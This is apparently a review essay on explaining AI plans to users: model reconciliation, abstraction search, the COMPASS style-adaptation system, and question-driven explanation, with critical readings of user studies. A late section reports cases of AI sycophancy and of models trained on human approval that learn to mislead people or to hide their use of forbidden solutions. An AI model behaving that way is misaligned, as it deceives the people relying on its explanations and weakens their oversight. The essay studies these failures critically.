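| Roadworks on the ring road | 20 | 50 | 1 − 30/55 ≈ 0.45 | 0/20 = 0 |
| Shop's closing time | 20 | 75 | 1 − 55/55 = 0 | 0/20 = 0 |

The weight limit is the best explanation. Ignoring driving times also makes the plans equal, but only by changing the task. The roadworks explain a bit less than half the gap, and the closing time explains none of it.

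Preferring low perturbation causes a problem with the larger load, for which the small truck now needs 60 minutes and the large truck 75. Without the weight limit, the best plan in both cases is to send the large truck over the bridge in 20 minutes. Convergence is still 1, but perturbation is 40/60, or about 0.67. More generally, if a user thinks there is a better plan because they don't know about some restriction, removing that restriction must allow a better plan, so perturbation must be above zero. A search that required zero perturbation would therefore always reject a missing restriction whose absence made the plan look second-best. Perturbation is probably more useful for choosing between facts that the user is equally likely to lack.

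### What people say when they explain plans

In the 2026 study, Krarup and colleagues examined whether people explain plans in this way themselves. They gave 20 people four planning problems, described in words and pictures, with two questions about why a constraint made each plan worse or made the task impossible. The participants produced 160 explanations. The researchers judged that 123 of these gave a cause, while the other 37 only described how the plans differed, for example that one had more steps.

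They found at least one abstraction in 151 of the explanations (94%). This figure is less striking because they counted any condition, duration or quantity that a person blamed for the difference, and it would be hard to answer the questions without mentioning one.

What happened when they removed those details from the problems is more informative. The explanations contained 265 abstractions in total:

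- 159 (60%) removed the whole difference between the plans, and 127 of these left the original plan's cost unchanged
- 58 removed part of the difference
- 48 were irrelevant and removed none of it

Nearly one in five of the reasons people gave had no effect on the difference between the plans, even though the participants had all the information they needed. Many of these irrelevant reasons came from a problem about a satellite with two cameras. People wrongly blamed the time it took to switch on and calibrate the second camera, when the satellite could do both during other steps. A reader would probably have accepted this plausible answer, but a formal search would have rejected it, because removing those times doesn't reduce the difference between the plans. This seems to me the strongest argument for computing explanations rather than imitating the ones people write.

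The measures can also be too strict. One question was why delivering meat and cereals became impossible with a large truck that had no refrigeration. Sixteen explanations mentioned that the truck was too heavy for the bridge, which the researchers classed as only a partial cause. If the truck could cross, the delivery would be possible, but the driver would have to go to the butcher first to keep the meat from spoiling, which makes the round longer than the original. Yet someone who asks why a task is impossible will usually be satisfied with a fact whose removal would make it possible.

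Krarup and colleagues recommend that automatic explanations be minimal, but their data only weakly support this. Of the 151 explanations with an abstraction, 71 had one, and the rest had between two and five. The study also recorded what people write, which may not be what helps a reader. The same group uses the findings in *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences* to guide a search towards the kinds of abstraction that people chose.

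### Does the level of detail affect what people can do?

In *Generating Instructions at Different Levels of Abstraction*, Köhn, Wichlacz and colleagues (2020) measured people's performance as well as their opinions. They had people build a bridge or a house in the video game Minecraft by following instructions from a planner. The planner's model included facts about the person, such as whether they knew how to build a railing. One version of the system gave every instruction block by block. Another gave instructions such as "build a railing", on the assumption that people knew all the larger parts. A third taught each part block by block the first time and used its name from then on. Between 20 and 25 people tried each version of each task.

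These are the averages for people who completed the bridge, which had railings of an unusual shape:

| | Block by block | Teach, then name | Name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time (seconds) | 177.0 | 172.5 | 275.5 |
| Mistakes | 18.5 | 18.6 | 36.9 |
| Rating of instructions (1 to 5) | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| First railing (seconds) | 49 | 44 | 130 |
| Second railing (seconds) | 38 | 18 | 13 |

Wrongly assuming that people knew what the railing looked like nearly tripled the time for the first railing and doubled the number of mistakes overall. Once people had built one, though, the short instruction was the fastest. Teaching worked well because the system didn't have to guess whether people knew the part.

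Short instructions were expected to work best for the house, because people already know what a wall is. People built the walls fastest with them, in 76 seconds compared with 97 for block-by-block instructions. But they lost far more time on the roof, where the first two rows took 155 seconds instead of 53. The system had chosen a sensible level of detail but expressed it badly. Köhn and colleagues traced the delay to a correct but convoluted sentence about where each row should go.

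Checking a plan differs from following instructions in how soon a misunderstanding shows up. A builder quickly finds out that an instruction is unclear because the next block doesn't fit, but someone approving a delivery plan may not find out that something was unclear until the truck reaches the bridge.

Level of detail also matters when there is no plan to show. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for explaining why a task can't be done. In its example, four friends want to share a taxi, and the booking system refuses. The method finds the simplest version of the problem that is still impossible, then simplifies it slightly more so that plans exist. It looks for subgoals that all of those plans have to reach and reports the first one that the real rules make unreachable. In the example, this subgoal is having three passengers in the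 taxi, because a new city rule allows no more than two.

One study compared explanations that name an unreachable subgoal with a list of three failed plans. Of the 39 people who gave valid responses, about 95% preferred a concise explanation that gave the subgoal, either alone or with one failed plan as an example. The others preferred the list.

A second test, with 60 valid responses, asked whether people wanted the subgoal or only an example of a failed plan. About 75% chose an option that included the subgoal, but two of the three options included it, so random choices would have given 67%. The preference for short explanations over long lists is therefore much better supported than the preference for subgoals over examples. Both tests asked people which explanation they liked after reading a dialogue between two other people, and neither checked what they had understood.

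### How good does the model of the user have to be?

The methods make different assumptions about what the system can know, and they go wrong in different ways.

| Method | What the system needs to know | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Model reconciliation (Chakraborti and colleagues) | All the user's beliefs about the task | Leaves out a fact that the user lacks |
| Lattice (Sreedharan and colleagues) | Which facts the user might lack, and an alternative they have in mind | Can't correct a false belief |
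| Vocabulary (Vasileiou and Yeoh) | Which words the user knows | Uses a word that the user recognises but misunderstands |
| Removing details (Krarup and colleagues) | An alternative that the user has in mind | Gives a true cause that the user already knew |

There is little evidence that a system can get the more demanding kinds of knowledge. In their computer experiments, Chakraborti and colleagues produced the "user's model" by deleting random parts of the planner's model. Vasileiou and Yeoh did much the same, as did Sreedharan and colleagues in 2019. In the search-and-rescue study, the researchers knew what each participant believed about the terrain because they had supplied the map. These are reasonable ways to test an algorithm, but they skip the difficult step of finding out what a real person thinks.

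Small errors also add up. If a system judged each of ten of a user's beliefs correctly 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Some errors don't matter because many beliefs have no bearing on a given plan, but the system may not be able to tell which of its judgments are wrong.

Model reconciliation also assumes that users can find the best plan once they have the right facts. The search-and-rescue study gives some reason to doubt this. Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the robot's route was already the best one on their own map. The scoring encouraged caution, which might account for some of these requests, but the researchers also took them as a sign that people find plans hard to evaluate. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2025) describe this gap in reasoning ability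 as one of the core challenges in explaining AI decisions. A user who knows about the weight limit and the roadworks may still not work out that 60 minutes is the best possible time.

For oversight, the worst errors are those in the planner's own model. Suppose the council has raised the bridge's weight limit, and a driver knows this but nobody has updated the planner. If the system assumes that the driver has never heard of any weight limit, it will mention the old limit in its explanation, and the driver can object. If it assumes that the driver also believes the old limit applies, it will leave the limit out as common knowledge, and the driver will have to notice the problem without help.

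Telling users something they already know wastes a little of their time, but it is a less serious mistake than leaving out something they could have corrected, which may let a bad plan through. None of the methods above allows for this difference, because they all either minimize the explanation's length or cap it.

In basic model reconciliation, corrections also only bring the user's model closer to the planner's, never the reverse. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this rule, a planner could give explanations that are false according to its own model. They mention that a user might dispute an explanation, but their method has no step for handling this.

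Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, test explanations on a simulated traveller who must find a way through a map without seeing all of it. A language model turns each explanation into guidance for the traveller, and the explanation scores higher if the traveller takes an efficient route and rarely has to re-plan. Across four experiments with 1,200 explanations and 24 maps, real people navigated better with high-scoring explanations than with low-scoring ones. A planner could screen its explanations this way before showing them to anyone. But the score rewards explanations that are easy to follow, so a clear explanation of a bad plan would presumably score well.

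*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no stored model of the user and lets the user and robot correct each other. The robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm that helps people with severe motor impairments. If a user asks, "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?", a language model identifies the object and action they mean. It then checks whether the robot can recognise such an object, whether the robot has located one nearby, and whether some condition blocks the action. The first mismatch becomes the explanation.

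In 40 test situations, each run three times without users, the system explained missing objects correctly every time and unmet conditions 79% of the time. Some failures came from obscure labels in the robot's model, such as the IKEA product name for a kitchen cabinet, which the language model sometimes took for an IKEA bag. Adding a small dictionary of such terms raised the 79% figure to 92%.

If the robot reports that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it's closed, and the system changes the robot's model to match. The driver at the depot would need this step. However, the system accepts what the user says about such conditions without checking, so a mistaken user can replace a correct fact with a false one.

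## How can a system adapt length, tone and layout to each reader?

Vázquez and colleagues designed COMPASS (Cognitive Modelling for Prompt Automated Synthesis), the system they tried out on the building site, to adapt the wording of explanations. A language model writes each explanation, and COMPASS controls the instructions it receives. COMPASS estimates how attentive the reader is and how much they understand, looks up how often similar readers have accepted each style of explanation, and instructs the language model to use the style with the best expected score. It doesn't compare the user's beliefs with the planner's model.

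### Twelve ways to ask for the same explanation

COMPASS fills in blanks, or *slots*, in a standard prompt. One slot names the reader's profile, and three others set the style:

- level of detail: a long, detailed answer or a short summary of the essentials
- tone: technical and formal, or casual and conversational
- format: numbered steps, a single paragraph, or bullet points

These options make twelve styles (2 × 2 × 3) for each profile. The rest of the prompt is the same for everyone and contains instructions to outline the sequence of actions, explain the *Pareto front* (the set of plans that can't get cheaper without becoming less likely to succeed) and present the best plan on it. The language model also receives the original mission description, the planner's input file and the finished plans.

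The language model therefore selects which facts to include. If COMPASS prompts it for a short summary of the building-site plan, the model might keep the retry limits or drop them. Vázquez and colleagues acknowledge that its output can vary even when the prompt stays the same.

### Estimating a state that nobody can see

COMPASS fills the slots using a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a mathematical model for making decisions when part of the situation is hidden. The system uses the clues it receives to calculate a probability for each thing the hidden part might be. This set of probabilities is its *belief state*. The reward for each choice depends on the hidden part. Solving the model produces a *policy*, which gives the choice with the highest expected reward for each belief state.

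COMPASS cannot directly observe the reader's attention and understanding, so it uses a separate program to predict whether each is low, medium or high. Because these predictions are sometimes wrong, the designers enter the probability of every combination of true and predicted level for each profile.

Suppose the program only distinguishes low attention from high and is right 80% of the time, and that 20% of roboticists have low attention in the morning and 60% in the evening (all these figures are invented). If the program predicts low attention for a roboticist in the morning, the probability that it is right is (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5. In the evening, the probability rises to (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.86, because low attention is more common then.

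Vázquez and colleagues argue that asking readers what they want would burden them, and that people's stated preferences are often inconsistent. They therefore make feedback in COMPASS optional and limit it to a single "accept" or "reject". They compare this with call centres, where only some customers fill in the feedback form. Vazquez (2026), in *How can LLMs learn to 'read the room'?*, gives an everyday reason to track attention: an explanation that makes sense at 9 AM may be too complex for the same person at 6 PM.

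However, Vázquez and colleagues didn't build the program that predicts attention. They assume one will be available, and point to research on estimating people's mental state from eye movements, heart rate and how they use software.

Even expertise, which changes more slowly than attention, can be hard to infer. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant for a company's data platform. In a sample of internal queries, experts wrote longer questions than intermediate users and used more jargon. In a timed exam, the pattern reversed because novices often copied the exam questions into the assistant. A system that judged users by their wording could have mistaken these novices for experts and given them terse, technical answers. *ExPerT* (2026) combines wording with keystroke patterns, which might help separate copied text from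 a user's own.

Vázquez and colleagues chose a POMDP over simpler methods, such as fixed rules, because they say the simpler methods require direct access to the reader's mental state or strong assumptions about it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar design by Soni (2024), in which the hidden part is the user's type and the types come from data on earlier users.

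In the POMDP that Vázquez and colleagues publish, choosing an option has no effect on the reader's attention or understanding, and the reward for filling one slot doesn't depend on the others. As published, COMPASS therefore can't learn that readers like long explanations as numbered steps but hate them as paragraphs. The best policy is to pick the best option for each slot separately, which takes only simple arithmetic. A POMDP could also represent an explanation that tires its reader or teaches them something, and that would be a better reason to use one.

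### Turning acceptances into a score

For each profile, COMPASS counts how many times readers have accepted and rejected explanations that used a given option. It estimates the probability of acceptance, r, as:

r = (accepted + 1) / (accepted + rejected + 2)

The extra numbers have the same effect as starting with one acceptance and one rejection. An option with no feedback gets 0.5, and one early click can't push the estimate to 0 or 1. COMPASS then calculates the option's utility, which is the reward for choosing it:

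Utility = 5 + k × 15 × r^0.88

Here k is 1 if the option matches the reader's state of mind, 0.75 if it partly matches and 0.5 if it doesn't. The score starts at 5 because Vázquez and colleagues consider a poor explanation better than none. They set the maximum at 20 to leave enough room between good and bad options, but note that changing either number wouldn't affect which option scores highest.

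The exponent 0.88 comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people value gains and losses. It makes the same rise in acceptance count slightly more for an unpopular option than for a popular one. For a matching option, a rise from 20% to 30% adds 1.56 points, while a rise from 80% to 90% adds 1.35.

Vázquez and colleagues demonstrate the method with a scenario on the building site. A non-expert logs in and gets a short, casual list, then an AI expert logs in and gets a detailed, technical paragraph. Before that expert returns, other AI experts judge explanations written as paragraphs.

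| AI experts' feedback on paragraphs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 29 | 34 |
| Rejected | 8 | 57 |
| Estimated acceptance, r | 30/39 ≈ 0.77 | 35/93 ≈ 0.38 |
| Utility if the paragraph matches | 16.9 | 11.3 |

Paragraphs no longer have the highest score, so the expert now gets numbered steps. This switch is a sensible response to the feedback, but it could happen slowly. Readers rejected 49 of the 54 new explanations, yet r fell only to 0.38 because old verdicts count as much as new ones. If numbered steps had no feedback and matched equally well, readers would have to reject paragraphs 22 times in a row before numbered steps overtook them. That might take weeks at a site with three roboticists.

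The policy also never experiments. If readers accepted paragraphs 60% of the time, COMPASS would keep choosing them over an untested layout that readers would have accepted 90% of the time. Each click also covers the whole explanation, so when a reader rejects a technical paragraph, the click doesn't show whether the tone, length or layout was the problem.

### A shorter explanation at the end of the day

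At the end of the scenario, the AI expert logs in after a long working day. Their predicted attention is now lower, so COMPASS switches to a short explanation in bullet points and keeps the technical tone. Vázquez and colleagues intend this to reduce reading effort and make the key points easy to find.

To see how the switch works, suppose roboticists accept long explanations 75% of the time and short ones 60%. Long explanations match high attention and short ones match low attention. The factor k is 1 when length and attention match and 0.5 when they don't. COMPASS weights each value of k by the probability of the corresponding attention state.

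| When the program predicts low attention | Probability that attention is low | Long explanation | Short explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 0.50 | 13.7 | 12.2 |
| Evening | 0.86 | 11.7 | 13.9 |

With these figures, the short version is the better choice when the probability of low attention is above about 65%. In the evening, there is still a 14% chance that the roboticist is alert and could have used more detail.

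Only k connects attention to explanation length, and the designers set its value. The acceptance counts combine responses from tired and alert readers, so COMPASS can't detect whether tired roboticists actually prefer long explanations. If tired roboticists kept rejecting short explanations, the score for short explanations would fall for alert roboticists too.

Shortening the explanation is also risky for oversight. A tired person is presumably more likely to miss an error, and a shorter explanation leaves them fewer facts to find it with. Vazquez warns that a simple summary might hide critical risks from an expert, yet in the scenario an expert gets a simple summary at the end of the day.

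A tired reader may skim a long explanation and take in less than they would from a short one. An exam that Li and colleagues ran gives this some support. They analysed results from 13 people, who had ten minutes for each set of eight questions and used both an ordinary assistant and one that fitted its answers to their expertise. With the fitted answers, which were longer for novices, average scores on questions where people used the assistant rose from 58.1% to 62.0%, but ratings of mental demand also rose, from 5.00 to 5.31. When four of the novices later compared answers without a time limit, they preferred the fitted ones at least 78% of the time. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest that people want less text under pressure, even if they prefer the longer version when they have time.

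None of this shows that a tired person finds more errors with a short explanation. If the plan can wait, it would be safer to have the expert approve it in the morning. If it can't, the summary should at least keep the facts the expert is best able to dispute.

Another system shortens explanations on safer grounds. In *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025) use a record of what the robot has already explained to each user. Their most successful version works as follows:

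1. After each explanation, a language model lists the facts that the user should have learned from it.
2. When the user asks something new, a language model first writes a full explanation.
3. The system searches the user's list for related facts. It estimates the probability that the user still remembers each one as e^(−λt), where t is the time since the explanation and λ is how quickly the user forgets.
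4. If it finds any related facts, a second request to the language model shortens the explanation accordingly. Otherwise, the user gets the full version.

In simulated conversations about a kitchen robot and a hospital robot, leaving out facts the robot had already explained cut explanations by 39% on average when the user had heard about the topic a week earlier, and by 26% after a month. On new topics, it cut them by less than 5%. Gebellí and colleagues didn't test the system on real users, and its record contains what the robot explained, which the user may not have taken in. Still, the user has been given the missing facts at least once, whereas COMPASS may leave out facts that a tired reader has never seen.

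### What readers noticed

Vázquez and colleagues tested explanations on 32 people: 15 AI experts, 4 domain experts and 13 non-experts. Each person read explanations of the building-site plan and a farm plan, written in the style that COMPASS's policy had chosen for their profile. AI experts got detailed, formal paragraphs; domain experts got detailed, formal bullet points; and non-experts got short, casual lists.

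Many readers couldn't tell which style they had been given. For the building site, 26 of the 32 recognised the tone, but only 4 of the 13 who read a list called it a list, while 7 called it bullet points. Vázquez and colleagues found that some of the lists mixed numbers with bullet symbols. Of the 19 people who read a "detailed" explanation for the building site, 12 described it as a summary. On the farm plan, 13 of the 19 recognised the detailed version. Vázquez and colleagues suggest that people found it hard to judge length without another explanation for comparison.

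This also affects the scoring. If COMPASS specifies a long explanation but the reader rejects the result as too short, the rejection counts against long explanations.

Participants then chose the detail, tone and format they preferred, and received a second explanation in that style. They rated all three features of both explanations from 1 to 5. The table shows how many of these ratings rose, stayed the same or fell.

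| Group | Building site: rose / same / fell | Farm: rose / same / fell |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 21 / 14 / 10 | 24 / 10 / 11 |
| Non-experts | 16 / 10 / 13 | 17 / 15 / 7 |
| Domain experts | 3 / 2 / 7 | 4 / 3 / 5 |

The AI experts' ratings improved most, largely because of the layout. For the farm plan, 11 of the 15 had rated the format of their original paragraph only 2 out of 5. The domain experts' average rating for the building site fell from 4.5 to 3.6, though with four people this could easily be chance.

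The ratings are also hard to compare because people first rated how appropriate each feature was, and then whether it was better than before. All four domain experts gave the original building-site tone 5 out of 5, so their rating couldn't rise, and someone who found the new tone equally good might reasonably have answered 3 to the second question.

A more basic problem is that the second explanation followed the participants' own choices rather than a policy that COMPASS had updated. The study tested whether people like what they ask for, so it couldn't show whether COMPASS can infer people's preferences from clicks and predicted attention. Most participants said that the second explanation helped them understand the plan better, but they had just read another explanation of the same plan, which would probably have helped whatever the style of the second.

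In a separate study, five computer scientists read all 72 explanations the language model had produced for the two missions. They tried to identify which of the three profiles each explanation was meant for, and could answer "unsure". They were right 49.8% of the time for the building site and 62.4% for the farm, compared with about 33% for random guessing. They recognised explanations for non-experts least often, at 36.7% for the building site and 23.3% for the farm.

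Vázquez and colleagues think many explanations seemed written for AI experts because of the technical terms in the plans. The prompt probably contributes, since it requires even the casual version for a non-expert to explain the Pareto front. None of the five raters worked in finance, so they may also have been poor judges of what an accountant would want.

Matching an explanation to its reader is also hard outside planning. In *ELI-Why* (2025), people read GPT-4's answers to 400 "why" questions, with each answer written for one of three levels of education. Readers perceived the intended level only about half the time.

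### What happens when acceptance is the reward?

COMPASS counts an explanation as a success when the reader accepts it, but a reader who clicks "reject" may be objecting to the plan rather than the explanation. If a plumber rejects a long explanation because they doubt the 95% success rate it gives for the robot, COMPASS lowers the score for long explanations. If the plumber then accepts a short one that omits the figure, COMPASS raises the score for short explanations. Over many plans, COMPASS could come to favour explanations that leave out what readers might object to.

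Separate buttons for the plan and the explanation would help but wouldn't fix the problem entirely, because a reader may be happy with an explanation that leaves out the one fact they would have disputed.

In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of giving people the explanations they like. Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city. At each junction, an assistant suggested a direction and explained it with a sentence, a highlighted picture or a decision tree. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and the explanations for these mentioned an irrelevant feature, such as the weather, that participants had learned to watch for. After each junction, participants said whether they wanted that type of explanation again.

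One version of the assistant chose explanations using only these votes. A balanced version also tracked which types of explanation had led each person into mistakes. It gave more weight to the person's votes when it predicted they would go the right way, and more weight to their record of mistakes when it predicted they would make one.

The version that followed the votes got significantly more positive votes than the balanced one (p = 0.02), but people using it accepted significantly more wrong advice (p = 0.02) and took longer routes (p = 0.04). This is close to a direct test of COMPASS's reward, and the result counts against rewarding acceptance. The samples were small, since the 60 participants were split among four comparisons. Silva and colleagues found no significant difference between the balanced version and one that gave everyone sentences. A single good format may do as well as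 personalisation, if the designers know which format that is.

The same problem can arise in training a language model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that several changes together had probably weakened the main reward that limited sycophancy. Before the release, OpenAI gave more weight to users in a small trial, who liked the new version, than to some expert testers, who felt that something was slightly off.

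*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how often people approved answers and how often those answers were correct in question-answering and programming tasks. Training on human feedback raised approval more than correctness and made people more likely to approve wrong answers.

Explanations can get worse even when answers improve. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave a small language model maths problems with some solutions it was told not to use. A second model, trained to predict which responses people prefer, scored the small model's attempts. Keeping the best-scoring of 16 attempts, instead of taking a single one, raised the share of correct answers from 75.2% to 93.6% but lowered the share of explanations that admitted using the solutions from 2.7% to 1.7%. The scoring model was given only the text, so it couldn't detect where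 an answer had come from.

COMPASS has much less room to go wrong in this way, because it doesn't retrain the language model and can only choose among twelve sets of instructions. The main danger is that it will learn to choose instructions that produce summaries omitting what a reader would have challenged.

A better reward would be whether people make the right decision after reading the explanation. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, on a different task in which people judged whether a person or an AI had written a short text. The explanations were hints about what to look for. They collected 21,263 judgements from 2,452 volunteers and used them to train a program that predicts q, the probability that someone who sees a given text and its hints will judge correctly. They then used 1 + log q, with a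 minimum of −5, as the reward for training a language model to write hints. The logarithm heavily penalises hints that are very likely to mislead.

In a test with 693 people, those who saw these hints were right 63.7% of the time, after adjusting for differences between people and texts. Those who saw hints trained on an AI judge's preferences were right 51.0% of the time, barely better than guessing. For AI-written texts, the judge had preferred hints suggesting a human author in more than 83% of cases.

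COMPASS could adopt this idea without changing its formula by counting readers' correct and incorrect judgements of practice plans instead of acceptances and rejections. Some of these plans would be sound and others would contain planted errors. Suppose readers accept a short summary 80 times out of 100 and a long explanation 60 times, but judge 55 practice plans out of 100 correctly with the summary and 70 with the long explanation. Counting acceptances gives r values of 0.79 for the summary and 0.60 for the long explanation, so COMPASS would choose the summary. Counting correct judgements gives 0.55 and 0.70, so it would choose the long explanation.

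The practice set would need sound plans as well as faulty ones, because otherwise explanations that made people reject every plan would score best. It would also need real readers. When Shu and colleagues trained their system on a language model's judgements instead of people's, the resulting hints brought people's accuracy to only 55.1%.

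## Is it better to let users ask than to guess what they need?

COMPASS and the methods that model a user's beliefs have to predict what users need before they say anything. A system that answers questions can avoid much of this prediction, because people tend to ask about whatever they don't understand. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Goal-Conflict Explanations in Planning via Multi-Agent LLMs*, build on philosophers who treat a request for an explanation as a sign of a particular gap in understanding. The wording of the question helps locate that gap. Someone who asks "Why can't I deliver this package?" needs to know what is preventing the delivery, while someone who asks "What if the truck had 20 more litres of fuel?" needs to know how the extra fuel would change the plan. If they doubt something the answer depends on, they can ask about that next.

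Questions can also bring out facts that the user has and the planner lacks. Suppose the depot's driver knows that the bridge's weight limit has gone up. If the driver asks "Why not send the large truck over the bridge?", the answer has to mention the old limit, and the driver can correct it. This is probably the best argument for dialogue in oversight, though it depends on the driver thinking to ask.

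Users can set the level of detail in the same way. *Argument Schemes for Explainable Planning* (Mahesar and Parsons, 2020) proposes starting with a summary of the whole plan and letting the user ask about any action, state or goal in it. Its example is a plan that turns a tower of four blocks into two towers of two. If the user asks about one move, the answer lists the conditions that make the move possible, the state it leads to and the goal it achieves. A user who is happy with the summary doesn't have to read this. These answers only show that a move is possible and useful, so a user who wants to know why the planner didn't choose a different move needs a comparison.

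### Re-planning with the user's alternative

People seem to want comparisons. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people videos of three planning scenarios and collected 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions. The researchers could treat 151 as contrastive. Most often, in 75 questions, people asked why an action was in the plan rather than left out. In another 35, they asked why the planner had chosen one action over another at a certain point. Most of the rest were about missing actions, order or timing.

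People often leave the alternative unstated, which makes it easy to answer the wrong question. Krarup and colleagues retell a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton, who, when asked why he robbed banks, replied that that was where the money was. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything at all. Their system avoids this problem by having users build a question from a menu. It then works as follows:

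1. The system turns the user's alternative into a constraint and adds it to the planning model.
2. The same planner solves the constrained problem.
3. The system checks the new plan against the original model.
4. The user sees both plans side by side, with their costs and with the differences highlighted.
5. The user can accept either plan or add another constraint.

The system only requires the user and the planner to use the same names for actions and objects. It doesn't need a record of what the user believes.

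In one example, two robots called Tom and Jerry move pallets around a warehouse with six shelves. A robot has to set up a shelf before anyone can put a pallet on it. The original plan takes about 20 minutes. Tom sets up shelf 1 at minute 8, long before Jerry brings the pallet, so a user might ask why Tom doesn't do it at least 8 minutes later. In a new plan with that delay, Tom sets up the shelf at minute 17 and is then in Jerry's way. The work finishes 7.5 minutes later, and Tom does nothing useful with the time he saves, so the early start looks sensible.

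The delay depends partly on how well the planner solved the new problem. Going by the durations in the example, Tom could have started about a minute earlier and still met the user's condition, which would have cut the delay to about 6.5 minutes. Many planners return a workable plan without proving it is the best one, so a weak alternative can make the original look better than it is.

Sometimes the planner finds no alternative. Krarup and colleagues generated random questions about 12 benchmark problems, and the planner failed to find a plan in time for 86 of the 840 constrained versions. A user who gets no answer can't tell whether their idea is impossible or just hard to plan for.

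Some of the random questions led to better plans than the original. In one problem about moving and stacking crates, a constraint cut the plan's duration by about a third, from 256 units to 171. So a question can expose a poor plan even if the person asking it hasn't noticed anything wrong.

In a further study, 20 volunteers imagined working in the warehouse and asked questions until they were satisfied. Ten saw the two plans with their costs shown and their differences highlighted, and the other ten saw only the plans side by side. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 in the first group and 3 in the second. Both groups could ask questions, and the study measured satisfaction, so it gives no evidence about whether asking improved anyone's judgement.

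The participants' comments are more informative. Participants found the comparison useful for seeing how a change would affect the plan, but several also wanted reasons. One expected a good explanation to show "the logic behind the reason that a specific action has been decided", and another wanted "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else". A third participant would have preferred an explanation written as a sentence. Re-planning shows that Tom's late start adds 7.5 minutes, but the user has to compare two lists of actions to work out that Tom is blocking the shelf. The abstraction-based methods described earlier could help by searching for the cause of the difference.

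### When the user wants more than any plan can achieve

Re-planning is less helpful when a user has a long list of goals and no plan can achieve them all. The user then needs to know which goals are incompatible and what they would have to give up. Two kinds of set provide this information:

- A *minimal unsolvable subset*, or conflict, is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although some plan would work if any one of them were dropped.
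- A *minimal correction set*, or correction, is a set of goals that the user could give up to make all the others achievable, where giving up only part of the set would not be enough.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) illustrates conflicts and corrections with a family's afternoon. A parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Cooking and the match both happen in the evening, so the parent can't do both. The only conflict is {cooking, match}, and there are two corrections, {cooking} and {match}. Shopping is in none of these sets because it doesn't conflict with the other activities.

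Suppose the current plan includes shopping and the match. The system can answer several questions about cooking from the same two kinds of set.

| Question | What the system looks up | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why isn't cooking in the plan? | Conflicts between cooking and goals in the plan | It conflicts with the match |
| What if I insist on cooking? | The same conflicts | You would miss the match |
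| Can I cook as well? | The same conflicts | No |
| How can I cook? | Corrections that keep cooking | Give up the match |

Let X be the goals in the question, T the goals that the current plan achieves and F the goals it doesn't. For the first three questions, the system takes each conflict K that lies within T ∪ X and removes X from it. Here K is {cooking, match} and X is {cooking}, which leaves {match}. For "how?", the system takes each correction that contains no goal in X and removes F from it, because the user isn't getting those goals anyway. This also leaves {match}. If either calculation produces several sets, the system discards any that contain a smaller one.

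"Why not?" and "how?" have the same answer here, but they can differ when there are more conflicts. Suppose shopping also clashes with the match, so {shopping, match} is a second conflict. Every correction must now include at least one goal from each conflict, which leaves {match} or {cooking, shopping}. If the plan includes cooking and shopping, and the parent asks why it leaves out the match, the system finds two separate obstacles. If the parent asks how to get to the match, the answer is to give up both cooking and shopping. A parent who heard about only one obstacle might give up cooking and find that the match was still impossible.

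The sets don't determine which goals to drop. Fouilhé and colleagues suppose that the parent values the match at 3, cooking at 2 and shopping at 1. With the original conflict, the best choice is to keep the match and shopping, worth 4 in total. With the added conflict, both corrections leave goals worth 3, so the parent would have to choose on other grounds.

### Does knowing about conflicts lead to better choices?

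Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, tested conflict explanations on three tasks, with about 100 people for each. The tasks were a delivery problem (15 possible goals, 37 conflicts), a family afternoon (13 goals, 25 conflicts) and a Mars rover mission (14 goals, 102 conflicts). Half the people could ask why a plan left out a goal or why no plan existed. The other half had to try different combinations of goals and see what the planner returned. Each goal was worth a fixed number of points, and a higher total earned a larger bonus. The planner did not use the points, so people had to find the best combination themselves.

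On the family afternoon, people with explanations scored significantly higher throughout the 30 minutes. On the delivery problem, they scored significantly higher from the 15th minute onward. On the rover mission, the two groups did not differ significantly, and their averages were almost equal by the end (p = 0.88). Eifler and colleagues think the rover mission required more practice. People who had already used the tool on another task did better on the rover mission, and among them the explanation group had a larger lead, though it was still not significant.

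The researchers' screening may have exaggerated the benefit. They removed anyone in the explanation group who asked no questions, which excluded a quarter of first-time users. They couldn't screen the other group this way because its members had no way to ask questions. If people who ignore the explanations also tend to put in less effort, removing them would raise the explanation group's average even if the explanations did nothing. The screening could also have affected the later tasks, because many people took part in more than one and always stayed in the same group. A fairer analysis would include everyone, whether or not they asked questions.

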